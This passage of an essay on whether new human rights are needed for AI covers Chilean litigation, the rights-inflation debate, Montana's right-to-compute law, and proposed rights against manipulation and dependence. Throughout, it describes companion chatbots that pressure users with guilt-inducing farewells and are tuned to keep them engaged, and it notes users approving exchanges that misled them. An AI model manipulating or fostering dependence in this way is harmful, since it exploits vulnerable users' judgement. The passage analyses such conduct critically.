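Her most inventive argument would be that the company did research on human beings without the consent that Law 20.120 requires, if its engineers had tested farewell messages on users to see which ones kept them in the app. The Supreme Court read that law broadly enough in *Girardi* to make the argument credible. It would fail if the company had run the tests on paid volunteers, and it would be weaker if Jana had not been among the users tested. Without this argument, she would have to persuade the judges that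 sending guilt-inducing messages to a lonely person is arbitrary in itself. She could quote the amendment's requirement that technology serve people, but it would not give the judges a test to apply.

Timing would also be a problem, because claimants normally have thirty days to bring a protection action. That deadline suits a single event better than a year of gradual influence. Jana could complain in January about the messages she received in December, but probably not about the sales pitch in May. Bravo notes that the Court of Appeals of Valparaíso rejected a case over an exchange of cryptocurrency for iris scans because the claimant had not established what act they were complaining about or that they had sued in time, and had also sued the wrong party.

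If she won, the Court could order the company to delete her data, so she should save her chat history first. It might also order the company to stop sending her such messages. She would have to bring an ordinary civil or consumer claim for the €160 and any damages, as she would in Europe. No order could give her back the promotion, and her case about her vote would be no stronger than it was under the European Convention.

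## The case against multiplying rights

Nobody in Chile's Congress voted against the final text of the 2021 amendment, but Chile still has no statute to carry it out. Critics of such rights usually object to "rights inflation", claiming that adding rights lowers the value or force of all of them. *The inflation of human rights* (Theilen, 2021) traces this objection back to the first responses to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

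People who agree on little else worry about rights inflation. Peters (2021), an international lawyer, points to Makau Mutua, a critic of Western dominance in international law, and to a commission set up by the Republican secretary of state Michael Pompeo, which reported in 2020 that more rights do not always bring more justice. Peters thinks lawyers should take a finding seriously if both accept it. But opponents can mean different things by "inflation", which covers at least five complaints that would each need different evidence.

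### Five complaints under one name

The oldest objection is that adding rights weakens all of them. The British philosopher Maurice Cranston argued in 1967 that the Universal Declaration had put welfare rights, such as paid holidays, beside real human rights, and that this pushed all of them towards "utopian aspiration". The economist Friedrich Hayek had written a year earlier that proclaiming such rights would destroy respect for the idea of a right. In their 2013 article *When Defending Liberty, Less Is More*, Mchangama and Verdirame counted 64 human rights agreements and argued that human rights now sometimes provide cover for dictatorships more readily than they protect citizens.

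If new rights dilute older ones, governments should respect the older rights less after new ones arrive, or the public should care less about violations. Cranston and Hayek predicted this but did not measure it. The new UN treaty against torture, which states agreed on in 1984 after decades of supposed devaluation, counts against their prediction. Mchangama and Verdirame's point about dictatorships has another possible explanation. Washington Monthly (2013) replied that the UN Human Rights Council and its predecessor have always been political bodies, so they might shelter dictators even if there were few treaties.

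New rights can also conflict with old ones. In a book reviewed by Dyevre (2023) in *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, the American law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg argue that protecting many rights produces clashes between claims, which makes it harder for citizens to agree that a government has violated any of them. The right to be forgotten, for example, limits the public's access to true information. A right against manipulation by AI would conflict with the company's freedom of expression, and perhaps with the wishes of users who like their AI companion as it is. Courts routinely weigh rights against each other, so a conflict alone is weak evidence against new rights. Supporting the objection requires cases in which a new right left an older one weaker or less predictable, and some critics of *Google Spain* would say it is such a case.

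Rights can also be too vague. The philosopher James Griffin complained that people use the term "human right" with hardly any criteria for when it is correct. If nobody can tell who owes what, a right gives its holder nothing to claim. It is easy to check whether a right has this problem by seeing if courts and agencies can identify the duty. Even after a Supreme Court order, the Chilean health agency found that the Emotiv headset fell outside its ordinary remit, which is good evidence for Griffin's complaint. But the fault was in the drafting, and twenty precise rights would cause less trouble of this kind than one vague one.

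Some critics are most concerned with who decides what rights require. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that citizens who disagree about this in good faith should settle it by voting. He points out that courts also decide by majority vote, but with far fewer voters. His argument applies to constitutional and treaty rights that judges can use to override legislation, and hardly at all to statutory rights. Evidence for it would be a series of laws that voters wanted, judges struck down and legislators could not restore.

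The last complaint is that lawmakers adopt rights instead of taking action. Declaring a right is cheaper and less controversial than setting up a regulator, which needs staff and makes enemies. Several researchers have tested this complaint by comparing what governments do before and after they adopt a right.

### Tests for a proposed right

In 1984 the Australian lawyer Philip Alston listed rights that people had recently claimed, including rights to tourism, sleep, disarmament and coexistence with nature. He said these rights had been "conjured up" by their supporters, and he proposed a form of quality control.

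Cranston had already proposed that a human right must be universal, practicable and of paramount importance. Alston doubted that a political body such as the UN could apply such criteria objectively, so he preferred to control the procedure. He started from the view of another lawyer, Richard Bilder, that a claim is an international human right if the UN General Assembly says it is. He therefore wanted the UN to study a proposal and invite comments on it before the vote.

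Theilen objects that a procedure must rest on some standard, if only to decide whose procedure counts. That problem has grown since 1984. Supporters of neurorights can now take their case to UNESCO, the Human Rights Council, the Council of Europe or a national parliament, and may get a different answer from each.

Two years after Alston's article, the General Assembly adopted some criteria without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Setting international standards in the field of human rights* (1986), also known as resolution 41/120, first calls on states to give priority to implementing the standards they already have. It then lists five guidelines for new human rights instruments, which should:

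1. be consistent with existing international human rights law;
2. be of fundamental character and derive from the dignity and worth of the human person;
3. be precise enough to create identifiable and practicable rights and obligations;
4. provide realistic and effective machinery for implementation where appropriate, including reporting systems;
5. attract broad international support.

The guidelines are soft law, and the resolution does not say how to treat a proposal that meets only some of them. The third is the most useful for AI. The "free will" right on Yuste's list would fail it because nobody could identify the obligation, but a ban on companies using hidden tactics to keep users in an app could pass. The third and fifth guidelines also work against each other, since governments most easily support a text that leaves their duties vague.

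The philosopher James Nickel described rights inflation as the devaluation of "the currency of rights", but he leaves room for new rights, only if they pass all of his tests. A proposed right should protect a very important good against a common and serious threat. The burdens it puts on others should be justifiable and no larger than necessary, and most countries should be able to fulfil it.

Protection against covert manipulation meets Nickel's tests fairly well, because a company can stop sending guilt-inducing farewells at little cost. It is unclear how serious the threat is, since the experiments found large effects on engagement but did not follow people for years. A right to be free from dependence on AI does worse on the tests, because honouring it might require a state to limit what adults choose to use.

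John Tasioulas, another philosopher, argues that an interest supports a human right only if it justifies an obligation on someone else, and that the obligation must be possible and not too burdensome. Everyone may have an interest in living among people with varied opinions, but that does not mean anyone could owe each of us such a society. Tasioulas would therefore keep human rights law from becoming a "blueprint for utopia", but his test allows new rights when a new threat creates a duty that somebody can perform.

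### Is "inflation" the right word?

Theilen thinks the metaphor of rights inflation is misleading. Anyone who says there are too many rights must already know which ones are surplus, and the metaphor provides no way to identify them. Griffin similarly admitted that people speak of proliferation only because they suspect that some declared rights are not true rights.

The same proposal can pass or fail depending on the critic's theory of human rights. Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian historian and politician, would limit human rights to what is "strictly necessary to the enjoyment of any life whatsoever". A right against manipulative chatbots would probably fail that test, because Jana still had a life throughout her year with the app. Griffin derives human rights from the ability to choose and pursue one's own idea of a good life, so a right against manipulation fits his theory very well. Someone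 who calls the right inflationary is therefore choosing between these theories.

Money is also a poor comparison because banknotes are interchangeable and rights are not. A new right to tourism does not reduce what a prisoner can claim under the ban on torture, unless it leaves judges less time for his case or the public stops taking rights claims seriously, and either effect would need evidence.

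Theilen goes further and argues that the metaphor favours the status quo. Critics have used it mainly against welfare rights and other claims that would restrict markets, and they tend to treat activists as a threat and established institutions as gatekeepers. When a claim sounds odd, Theilen would rather ask why. For example, the legal scholar Simon Rice has proposed a right of access to law that would reach beyond court cases. A critic worried about inflation might ask whether this means free buses to the nearest lawyer, while Theilen would ask why rural people should have to go without.

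This is a good way to begin a discussion, but it doesn't help a legislator reach a decision. Theilen's political diagnosis also fits technology less well than welfare, because rights can restrict a market but can also protect it from regulation. Theilen criticises only the dilution argument, accepts that new rights are not good simply because they are new, and shares many of the other objections to expanding human rights, such as the worry that legal language suits some social problems badly.

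One of Theilen's points matters for anyone who would rather reinterpret old rights. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights "inflation"* lists three things critics complain about: new rights, wider readings of old ones, and the use of human rights in new fields such as business. If rights lose value by covering too much, extending the right to private life to cover harms from chatbots dilutes it just as a new right would. Kettemann and Böck warn that new rights could dilute existing protection, so they would have to explain why their own broad readings do not.

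### Whether constitutional rights change what governments do

Chilton and Versteeg's *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* summarises the largest study of whether constitutional rights make a difference. For their 2020 book *How Constitutional Rights Matter*, they recorded which rights were in the constitutions of 194 countries between 1946 and 2016 and compared this with measures of how governments behaved.

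They first compared countries that had a right with countries that did not, and then compared countries before and after adopting it. Neither comparison is enough, because a country may add a right to its constitution at a time when its government is changing anyway. They therefore also compared each country that adopted a right with countries whose constitutions did not change over the same eleven-year period. In addition, they surveyed 200 constitutional experts in 100 countries, wrote case studies of five countries and ran survey experiments in Turkey and the United States.

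Freedom of religion, the right to unionise and the right to form political parties were associated with better outcomes, but free speech, freedom of movement, the ban on torture, and the rights to education and health care were not. Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who defends each right. A government that breaks its constitution usually suffers only if many citizens agree that it has done so and act together, which is difficult and sometimes dangerous. Churches, unions and parties can organise that resistance even where courts are weak, and they have a strong motive because they cannot function without the right. People who want to speak freely or avoid torture have no such organisation already in place.

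The experiments point the same way. Researchers told some Turkish respondents that a ban on Wikipedia violated their constitution's free speech clause, and told some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects for information violated the Bill of Rights. This information hardly changed support for the measures. The American result is particularly awkward for the dilution argument. The US Bill of Rights is short and more than two centuries old, so if scarcity gave rights their force, appealing to it should have changed more minds.

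Other research on social rights mostly agrees. *Rights Without Resources* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2017) reports that by 2012, 81% of constitutions included a right to education and 71% protected access to health care. Yet its study of 196 countries found no statistically significant or meaningful rise in government spending on either after countries adopted the rights. *Constitutional law meets comparative politics* likewise reports no correlation between how far courts protect welfare rights and what welfare states provide. *Social rights scapegoating* (Chilton, Eyzaguirre and Versteeg) disputes the claim that limited social rights in Chile's constitution helped to cause the country's inequality.

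*Realizing Social Rights* (Rosevear, 2017) provides contrary evidence from 195 countries between 2000 and 2015. It found moderately strong evidence that a constitutional right to health raises public spending on health care, but mixed evidence on people's health. A right to education was linked to higher primary school enrolment only in countries outside the civil law tradition, and even there the evidence was limited. A right to social security was not correlated with income inequality. The studies probably disagree about health spending partly because they cover different periods and use different methods, and their disagreement is a reason not to treat the null results as final.

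Dyevre calls the evidence in Chilton and Versteeg's book the strongest so far but warns against treating it as settled, because researchers cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries. The study covers only eight rights, which do not include privacy or mental integrity. Chilton and Versteeg think a constitutional right helps citizens agree on when a government has crossed a line. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, Linos questions how well a vague rule can do that, however high its status, and compares it to telling motorists to drive on whichever side of the road is safest.

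Freedom of thought shares an article with freedom of religion in the main treaties, but no organisation resembling a church depends on it. Users of companion chatbots are even harder to organise, since many are lonely and do not know one another. On Chilton and Versteeg's account, a bare constitutional right against manipulation would probably make little difference. It would be more likely to have an effect if consumer associations or unions could enforce it, and if it specified the forbidden conduct as clearly as a traffic rule.

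These studies measure how governments behave, but the user's complaint is about a company. A constitution that lets her sue the company directly, as Chile's does, may work better than the averages suggest, though none of the studies tested this.

### The right to a healthy environment

Alston's 1984 examples of new rights included a right to a clean environment. On 28 July 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none with eight abstentions. On Bilder's view, the vote made it a human right. Shany cites the recognition, along with a July 2025 advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice discussed the right, as a recent case of human rights law responding to changed conditions.

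Portugal put a similar right in its constitution in 1976, and by 2022 more than 150 countries had recognised one in a constitution, a statute or a regional treaty. Judges had been applying such rights for decades by then, so the Assembly's recognition mostly confirmed what national law already contained.

Two studies suggest that the national rights had some effect. David Boyd, a Canadian environmental lawyer who later became the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, found that 78 of 92 countries had strengthened their environmental laws after putting the right in their constitutions. The right may not have caused these changes, because many countries without it were passing such laws in the same years. *Do Constitutions Matter?*, a 2016 article by the economists Chris Jeffords and Lanse Minkler, used a statistical method designed to allow for the possibility that greener countries are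 more likely to adopt the right. It still found that countries with stronger constitutional protection had better environmental outcomes.

These findings seem to conflict with Chilton and Versteeg's theory, since breathing clean air does not require an organisation. But many experienced environmental groups bring cases. Pollution is also easy to measure, so a judge can compare a reading with a limit, whereas nobody has an equivalent instrument for manipulation.

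The precedent therefore gives only limited support to the case for a new right for AI harms. It weakens the claim that a right that looks fanciful in one decade can never win wide acceptance. But its supporters spent about forty years building it up in national law before the General Assembly voted, and the resolution still does not define what each state must do, so it would do poorly against the third guideline of 1986. Campaigners for rights over the mind have only Chile's amendment, one in a Brazilian state and a few bills.

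### Montana's right to compute

Some US lawmakers have created a new right that restrains regulators, whereas supporters of new rights usually expect them to restrain AI companies. Montana became the first state to create such a right when its governor signed Senate Bill 212 on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *Senate Bill 212*, 2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats the freedom to own and use computing technology as part of the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. State and local government may restrict the lawful private use of "computational resources" only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The term includes hardware, software, algorithms, platforms and services, so it covers a companion chatbot. The Act's test is similar to strict scrutiny, which American judges apply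 to the most serious restrictions on speech and which laws often fail.

If Montana's officials banned companion apps from pleading with users who try to leave, the company could argue that the ban restricted the intended use of its own software. The state would have to show that no milder measure, such as an on-screen warning, would work. It could rely on the act's list of compelling interests, which includes dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public. A chatbot that tells Jana how lonely it will be arguably deceives her, but one that asks whether she is leaving already does not, although the effect on her may be the same. The list also includes harm from people who knowingly distribute "harmful synthetic content", and the engineers' internal tests might help to prove knowledge. The list is not exhaustive, so a court could also accept protecting users' judgment as a compelling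 interest.

The act is less extreme than its name suggests. An earlier draft recognised only compelling interests in public health or safety, and the legislature dropped that limit. But the legislature also replaced a duty to build shutdown capabilities into AI systems that control critical infrastructure with a duty to write a risk management policy. Because the right is only statutory, it does not bind later legislatures, but agencies, counties and cities have to follow it and will probably be affected most.

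The same state offers an example of rights in conflict. The section of Montana's constitution from which the act takes its right to property also guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. Montana* (2024), the state's Supreme Court relied on that guarantee in ruling for young people who had challenged a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gas emissions in environmental reviews. If officials refused a permit for a gas-powered data centre, its owner could invoke the right to compute and the neighbours their right to a healthy environment. The neighbours would have the stronger position because a constitution outranks a statute. The owner would answer that the legislature had found that the constitution also protects the right to compute, and judges would have to decide whether to accept that finding.

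Similar bills have appeared in other states. According to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*, Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts such bills for conservative state legislators. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, presented the right as an answer to the more than 100 state laws on AI and related technology enacted in 2025. Critics quoted by Gizmodo expect large companies to benefit more than individuals. New Hampshire's bill went to further study in 2026 and, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, did not become law. In Ohio, a House committee has reported a similar bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*.

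## Rights proposed specifically for AI

Montana's right to compute protects AI users against the state. Most other AI-specific proposals would protect people from AI systems and the companies that sell them. The most comprehensive is Shany's bill of seven rights. Others include cognitive liberty, epistemic rights and a "right to friction". The proposals describe mostly the same harms and differ mainly in how clearly they define a duty that a company or government could follow.

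### Shany's AI bill of human rights

Shany developed his proposal at Oxford in 2024 and 2025, and held four expert consultations with human rights centres in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard and Pretoria. He thinks existing AI rules are either too vague or too technical to work as human rights. A human rights treaty usually lists between ten and thirty rights and explains what each covers and when a state may limit it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to take measures on dignity, transparency and similar matters, but gives little idea of which ones. Its drafters considered a detailed list of rights but dropped it because they doubted governments would agree. The rules in the EU's AI Act are very detailed, but often do not identify the human right behind them.

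Shany's bill would contain rights to:

1. access to safe and reliable AI systems;
2. protection of privacy against harmful uses of AI;
3. freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness;
4. transparency, including notice that one is dealing with an AI, and explanations of important decisions;
5. freedom from algorithmic manipulation;
6. a human decision and human-to-human interaction;
7. accountability for harms that AI causes.

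Some of the proposed rights mainly adapt existing law. Privacy and equality are already human rights, and a court could derive access to medical AI from the right to health. Shany thinks existing law only partly covers manipulation and barely covers human interaction.

The right to accountability would help people enforce the other rights. So many companies contribute to an AI system that a victim may not know whom to sue, and nobody may have intended or foreseen the harm. Shany suggests states could make companies liable without proof of fault, or make them prove that they did not cause the harm. He would also accept "safe harbours", which shield companies that follow the best industry standards, if victims have a compensation fund or something similar.

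Participants in the consultations broadly agreed that a global treaty was unlikely and that governments would weaken any treaty they adopted. Shany mentions international tensions and the current US administration's hostility to most AI regulation. Soft law would also postpone the question of whether human rights bind companies directly. His model for soft law is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which grew out of a framework that the UN's special representative John Ruggie presented in 2008. The principles influenced an EU law on corporate due diligence, but efforts to turn them into a binding treaty have so far failed. This suggests that soft law can shape later legislation but can also remain non-binding for a long time.

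Speed is another reason to start with soft law. In *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, Shany warns that protections may be too expensive or impossible to add later, and says universities, professional associations or civil society groups could adopt a bill of rights fairly quickly. But he also wants elected bodies to shape new rights because judges lack democratic authority, and a university has even less. He therefore suggests that the bill should start a public debate and leave the final wording to representative bodies.

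The participants disagreed about whether a new bill was necessary. Most accepted that AI-specific standards would be useful, but some preferred to let judges build on existing rights while scholars prepared detailed case studies and regulators dealt with one sector at a time. Shany attributes the split partly to different views on how much law judges should make, and partly to different estimates of what governments would agree to. Neither disagreement is about how much harm AI does, so better evidence of harm might not settle either.

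### The right not to be subject to algorithmic manipulation

Shany argues that manipulation by AI deserves its own rule because AI can collect vast amounts of data about people, map their emotional reactions and tailor its influence to each of them. The evidence that tailoring works is weaker than this suggests, since personalising arguments made them only slightly more persuasive in the large British experiment on political persuasion. A better reason for a separate rule is that a chatbot can pressure a user in private for months and respond to whatever the user tells it.

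The right would cover techniques that aim to weaken or get around rational decision-making by deliberately deceiving people or exploiting their biases and vulnerabilities. Shany's examples include AI systems that pretend to be human, disinformation, subliminal messages and "dark patterns" (interfaces designed to trick users into choices). The right could also cover emotion recognition and constant surveillance when used to steer people's conduct.

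Shany reads freedom of thought as an absolute ban on taking full control of someone's thinking. The new right would cover weaker influence and would be qualified. This is a sensible answer to the threshold problem, because courts could keep the absolute right narrow without leaving weaker influence unregulated.

He makes the right qualified because he thinks some manipulation is legitimate. A campaign may play on people's emotions to make them stop smoking, and an advert that steers them between two similar shampoos does little harm. People also agree to some manipulation, such as when someone talks to an AI companion as if it were a real person. A court would therefore consider both the means and the harm. He expects a body of examples to develop over time, much as discrimination law has gradually separated lawful distinctions from unlawful ones.

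The state's duty to protect people would also have limits. Making platforms filter out every false statement would be censorship, so Shany wants harm to other rights to be taken into account.

This draft has two weaknesses. The word "purposefully" could exclude a chatbot that learned to plead with users because pleading kept them online. A test based on what the company knew or should have found out would avoid this. The exception for consent is too broad. Someone who agrees to a fictional relationship has agreed to hear that the character misses her, but she may not know that the company uses such lines to sell subscriptions. Shany does say elsewhere that companies can manipulate people into consenting and that consent should carry little weight where the harm is serious.

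### The right to a human decision and human interaction

The right to a human decision would apply to decisions with serious consequences, such as those about immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment. Shany would treat an AI system's recommendation as a decision if officials routinely follow it, so an agency could not avoid the right by having a clerk approve every recommendation. The right to human interaction would cover sensitive relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or teacher and pupil. Neither right would cover trivial matters like a social media feed.

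One argument for a right to human-to-human interaction is that AI decisions may be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. This argument weakens as the systems improve, so Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* relies more on dignity. Shany argues that the power to decide someone's fate implies a higher rank, so people may feel that a machine with this power stands above them. They may also lose the empathy, humour and friendship that come with human contact. These concerns do not depend on how well the machine performs, but they do depend on what people regard as normal. Shany acknowledges this by limiting his claim to "the present transitional phase", in which people still expect human contact.

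A state could limit the right to a human decision where automation is cheap and people reasonably expect it, as with parking tickets, provided they could appeal. A system that combines AI and humans would satisfy the right if a human could genuinely reconsider the result. Shany finds the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR too generous, particularly the one for explicit consent. He would require a human in criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions even if the person concerned preferred a machine. In most other cases, he would respect a clear preference for AI if there were suitable safeguards.

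This right would do little about companion chatbots. It lets people insist on a human, such as a doctor, when an institution replaces its staff with software. Companion users have usually chosen the software themselves, and nobody has a duty to provide them with a human friend instead.

### Cognitive liberty, sovereignty and integrity

Cognitive liberty began as a proposal about drugs and brain technology. In Nautilus' *Will Neurotech Force Us to Update Human Rights?* (2022), Farahany called for it as a single new human right that would update the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. Her *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023) extends it to chatbots.

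She wants one approach to all technologies that affect the mind. In an interview for proto.life's *Social media artificial intelligence and the battle for your brain* (2023), she argued that neurotechnology, generative AI and social media do not need separate regulation because they raise the same issues. This avoids the main gap in most neurorights, which is that they cover only brain devices.

Farahany's right would let people use technologies that change their brains and refuse unwanted interference with their minds. These two sides work well together for a brain implant that one person wants and another does not, but they conflict when the same person wants a chatbot and is harmed by it. Farahany's essay calls for recognising rights against mental manipulation and for teaching people the skills of self-determination, but offers no rule for that conflict.

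Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, goes further and proposes a right not to be nudged without consent or towards behaviour that "serves corporate ends". Shop windows already nudge people towards such behaviour, so the right would fail for the same reason as a ban on all influence over thought. Her demand that AI agents act in their users' best interests is more promising, because lawyers and trustees already owe similar duties and courts know how to apply them.

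The related term "cognitive sovereignty" extends this protection to states. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) defines it as the capacity "of a state or individual" to protect neural processes from unauthorised outside influence, including foreign manipulation, and treats it as a matter of both national security and human rights. A state could invoke cognitive sovereignty to protect its citizens from hostile propaganda, but also to decide which foreign ideas they may read. Human rights are supposed to restrain that power, so a right against manipulation should belong only to individuals.

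The think tank Centre for Future Generations prefers the term "cognitive integrity", meaning people's capacity to direct their own attention, judgement and emotions towards their own goals without a system steering them. It derives this standard from seven articles of the EU Charter, including those on dignity, mental integrity and freedom of thought, and is not asking for a new right. Under this standard, influence is acceptable if a person could notice it, judge it against her own goals and contest it, and if the system does not exploit what it knows about her weaknesses.

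Its most useful proposal is for the centre to ask whether a particular design feature contributes to a known kind of harm, such as emotional dependency, without requiring proof that the feature is the only cause. Depression and addiction have many causes, so a company can always blame something other than its product, and a diagnosis comes only after months or years of harm. Under the proposal, a regulator could act before anyone became ill, for example against farewells that make users feel guilty.

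However, the centre sees a problem whenever an AI meets a need while the user exercises her own capacities less, which would include satellite navigation. It says capacities that people systematically bypass gradually waste away. This may be true, but the experiments so far were too short to show it. The centre also accepts that courts have not yet turned the Charter rights into standards for AI.

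### Epistemic rights

The philosopher Lani Watson uses "epistemic rights" to mean rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, starts with the four roles people have in a digital society. Each person learns things, and other people and companies learn things about her. She also belongs to a public that decides what counts as good evidence, and to a population whose combined data reveals patterns about everyone.

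Risse would strengthen existing rights in each role. People would have a right to better education about digital technology, and governments and companies would have to stop the systematic spread of falsehoods that undermines independent decisions. People could help shape how the digital system works, and would share control over the data that companies collect about them as a group. More speculatively, he suggests that people may need a right to go on exercising human intelligence if machines far more intelligent than them come to exist.

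Risse's approach covers harm to groups, such as a chatbot steering many voters the same way, but the rights are hard to apply. He offers them as a manifesto that still needs refinement. A duty to prevent falsehoods would require someone to decide what is false, and it would not apply to an AI that narrowed people's opinions using only true statements. Shared control over data would not help either, unless it covered how companies use the data.

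### A right against dependence

Shany's bill contains no right against dependence. The closest proposal is the "right to friction" in *The Right to Friction* (Valente, 2026), a post on a European Commission forum. "Friction" means resistance from the AI, such as a counterargument or a refusal to flatter. Valente would give users a right to know how much friction a system provides, a right to more on request, and protection against systems that steadily erode their ability to think things through "without consent or disclosure".

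Valente tries to measure the harm with a "deliberation deficit". It adds up, over a user's whole history, how far the friction fell below the minimum needed for independent thought, multiplying each shortfall by the user's level of autonomy. But Valente does not explain how to measure friction or find the minimum. Multiplying by autonomy also undermines the argument, because it gives a less autonomous user a smaller deficit from the same conversation, while Valente expects disadvantaged users to build up a deficit fastest.

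A second model describes how a user's wish for validation (V) and the validation the AI supplies (R) feed each other:

dV/dt = αVR − βV  
dR/dt = γV − δR

The company controls γ, which is how strongly the AI responds to a user who wants validation. Valente claims that use becomes compulsive when α equals β and that a higher γ brings this point closer, but γ does not appear in that condition. The equations do imply that V and R both die away if they start low enough, and both grow without limit if they start high enough. For any given starting level of R, doubling γ halves the level of V at which runaway growth begins. That supports Valente's worry about product design, but nobody can use the model as a legal standard until someone has measured its constants in real users.

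The idea of friction is better than the mathematics, and the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school experiment supports it. To turn the idea into a right, lawmakers would have to choose a duty, and there are three plausible ones:

- **An exit option.** The company would have to let users leave without pressure, and perhaps help them to reduce their use gradually.
- **Friction by design.** The system would have to encourage users to think for themselves, by default or on request.
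- **Human alternatives.** Schools, hospitals and public offices would have to keep enough staff for people who do not want to rely on AI.

Friction conflicts with a user's choice to rely on AI much more than the other two proposals do. An exit option respects both the choice to stay and a later choice to leave. Human alternatives do not restrict anyone, though they cost money and would not help someone whose only dependence is on a companion app. Compulsory friction would override adults who want a quick answer. If friction is voluntary, the people who ask for it are probably those who need it least. Valente describes them as highly reflective users who notice the lack of challenge and complain. A reasonable compromise would be to make friction the default for children and in education, with a setting that adults can change.

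If the protection against erosion applies only "without consent or disclosure", a company could comply by adding a paragraph to its terms, which Jana accepted in January.

A right against dependence itself would therefore not apply when a user chose to depend on an AI, but a right against induced dependence might. It would leave people free to consult an AI about everything, but forbid companies to use tactics such as pleading or guilt to make stopping harder. Most of those tactics would already violate a right against manipulation. A separate right would add most when a product is very hard to give up even though the company uses no deception or pressure, but in those cases it would also be hardest to say what the company had done wrong.

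### When cognitive liberty protects the chatbot

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) use cognitive liberty to argue against safeguards that discourage relationships with chatbots. They object to the assumption that people who form these relationships have misunderstood what chatbots are. Many autistic users, for example, know that they are talking to software and find it easier to think with than another person. Governments and companies nevertheless treat the relationship as a mistake to correct, by removing companion features, interrupting long conversations and prompting users to take a break.

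Their argument that this infringes cognitive liberty draws on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that an outside resource may be part of someone's thinking if she relies on it as she relies on her own memory. If so, a company that cuts off her long conversations with a chatbot is intervening in her mind. Bye and Kuhlmann add that the argument needs only the weaker premise that the chatbot supports her thinking. On either view, they say, whoever imposes the limit owes her a justification in proportion to what she loses. They cite OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many objected, and Bye and Kuhlmann say commentators treated the objections as proof of unhealthy dependence.

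This is a strong objection to rules aimed at users. A state that banned adults from having AI companions would interfere with their private life and possibly their freedom of thought, and it would have to show that no milder measure would work. The objection is much weaker against rules about a company's tactics. If the law banned chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, people could still talk to them for as long as they liked. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves oppose products designed to create dependence, and they worry that companies will misuse their argument.

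They also rely heavily on users' own accounts. Officials should listen to these accounts, but the accounts cannot settle whether someone has been harmed, since users in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations tended to approve of exchanges that had misled them. The fact that people have built their lives around a product does not by itself mean the company must keep it running. A claim to continued service is much more demanding than a claim to have one's mind left alone.

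Their practical suggestions would fit well into a law on dependence. Companies would publish and explain changes that affect long-term users, such as the removal of a model. Users could control what the system remembers, decide when a conversation ends, and challenge restrictions on their own use. Notice before a company withdraws a product would be a natural addition to the exit option, since suddenly losing a companion can hurt as much as being unable to leave it.

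A right of access to AI creates a similar conflict. Shany thinks the case for access grows stronger as societies come to depend on AI, and his version of the right includes a choice of systems where several are available. A user of a banned companion app could invoke this right, and so could its manufacturer on her behalf. His draft reduces the conflict by limiting the right to systems that are safe, reliable and cleared for use, and by allowing restrictions that pass the usual three-part test. Regulators would still have to explain why an app that comforts some users is dangerous enough to ban for everyone.

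A right to AI access could also weaken the right to human contact. A poor school district might give every pupil an AI tutor, say it had met its duty to provide access, and stop hiring teachers. Because each pupil holds both rights, the bill would need to state that providing AI access, though cheaper, does not replace human contact.

### Scoring three candidate rights

The UN General Assembly's five guidelines for new human rights instruments offer a way to compare the proposed rights, each stated here in its strongest plausible form. The first right would forbid companies to use AI to influence people by deceiving them or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The second would forbid designs that make people dependent and would guarantee that people can leave freely. The third would entitle everyone to conditions in which they can form and revise beliefs based on reasons and evidence.

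| Guideline | Against manipulation | Against induced dependence | For epistemic autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with existing rights | Yes, if qualified to allow for free expression | Yes, if adults may still choose to rely on AI | Doubtful, because the state would judge how people form beliefs |
| Fundamental | Yes | Partly: losing one's judgement matters more than losing long division | Yes |
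| Precise | Partly: passes if the law lists forbidden tactics | Partly: a free exit is clear, "dependence" is not | No |
| Enforceable | Yes, with access to chat records and company tests | Partly: exit is easy to check, gradual loss is not | No: often no identifiable victim or wrongdoer |
| Broad support | Partly: many AI texts address manipulation, few as a right | Little so far | Little for a right in this form |

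The right against manipulation is the strongest of these proposals. Its main defect is imprecision, which drafters can reduce by naming the banned tactics, such as false claims of urgency or appeals to guilt when a user tries to leave. The list will go out of date, so they would also need a general clause and a regulator with the power to add tactics. The underlying idea has fairly wide support. Shany finds concern about manipulation in the UN's Global Digital Compact, the African Union's AI strategy, and EU and Chinese rules, but few of these texts give individuals a right they could enforce.

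An inspector could check compliance with only part of the right against induced dependence. She can test whether users are able to cancel a subscription or delete an app, but she cannot tell whether a product will make someone worse at judging their friends in two years' time. Lawmakers could keep only the duty to let users leave, but that would be a consumer rule that hardly needs the status of a human right.

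A right to epistemic autonomy is too vague and too hard to enforce, even though the interest behind it may be the most important of the three. It is unclear what a company would have to do differently to comply. A company could respect the right against manipulation in every conversation and still leave users less inclined to think for themselves, and there would be no obvious moment when a court could say the breach occurred. Epistemic autonomy is more useful as a reason for other rules, such as teaching standards or audits of popular chatbots, than as a right one person could claim against another.

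### Jana's claim

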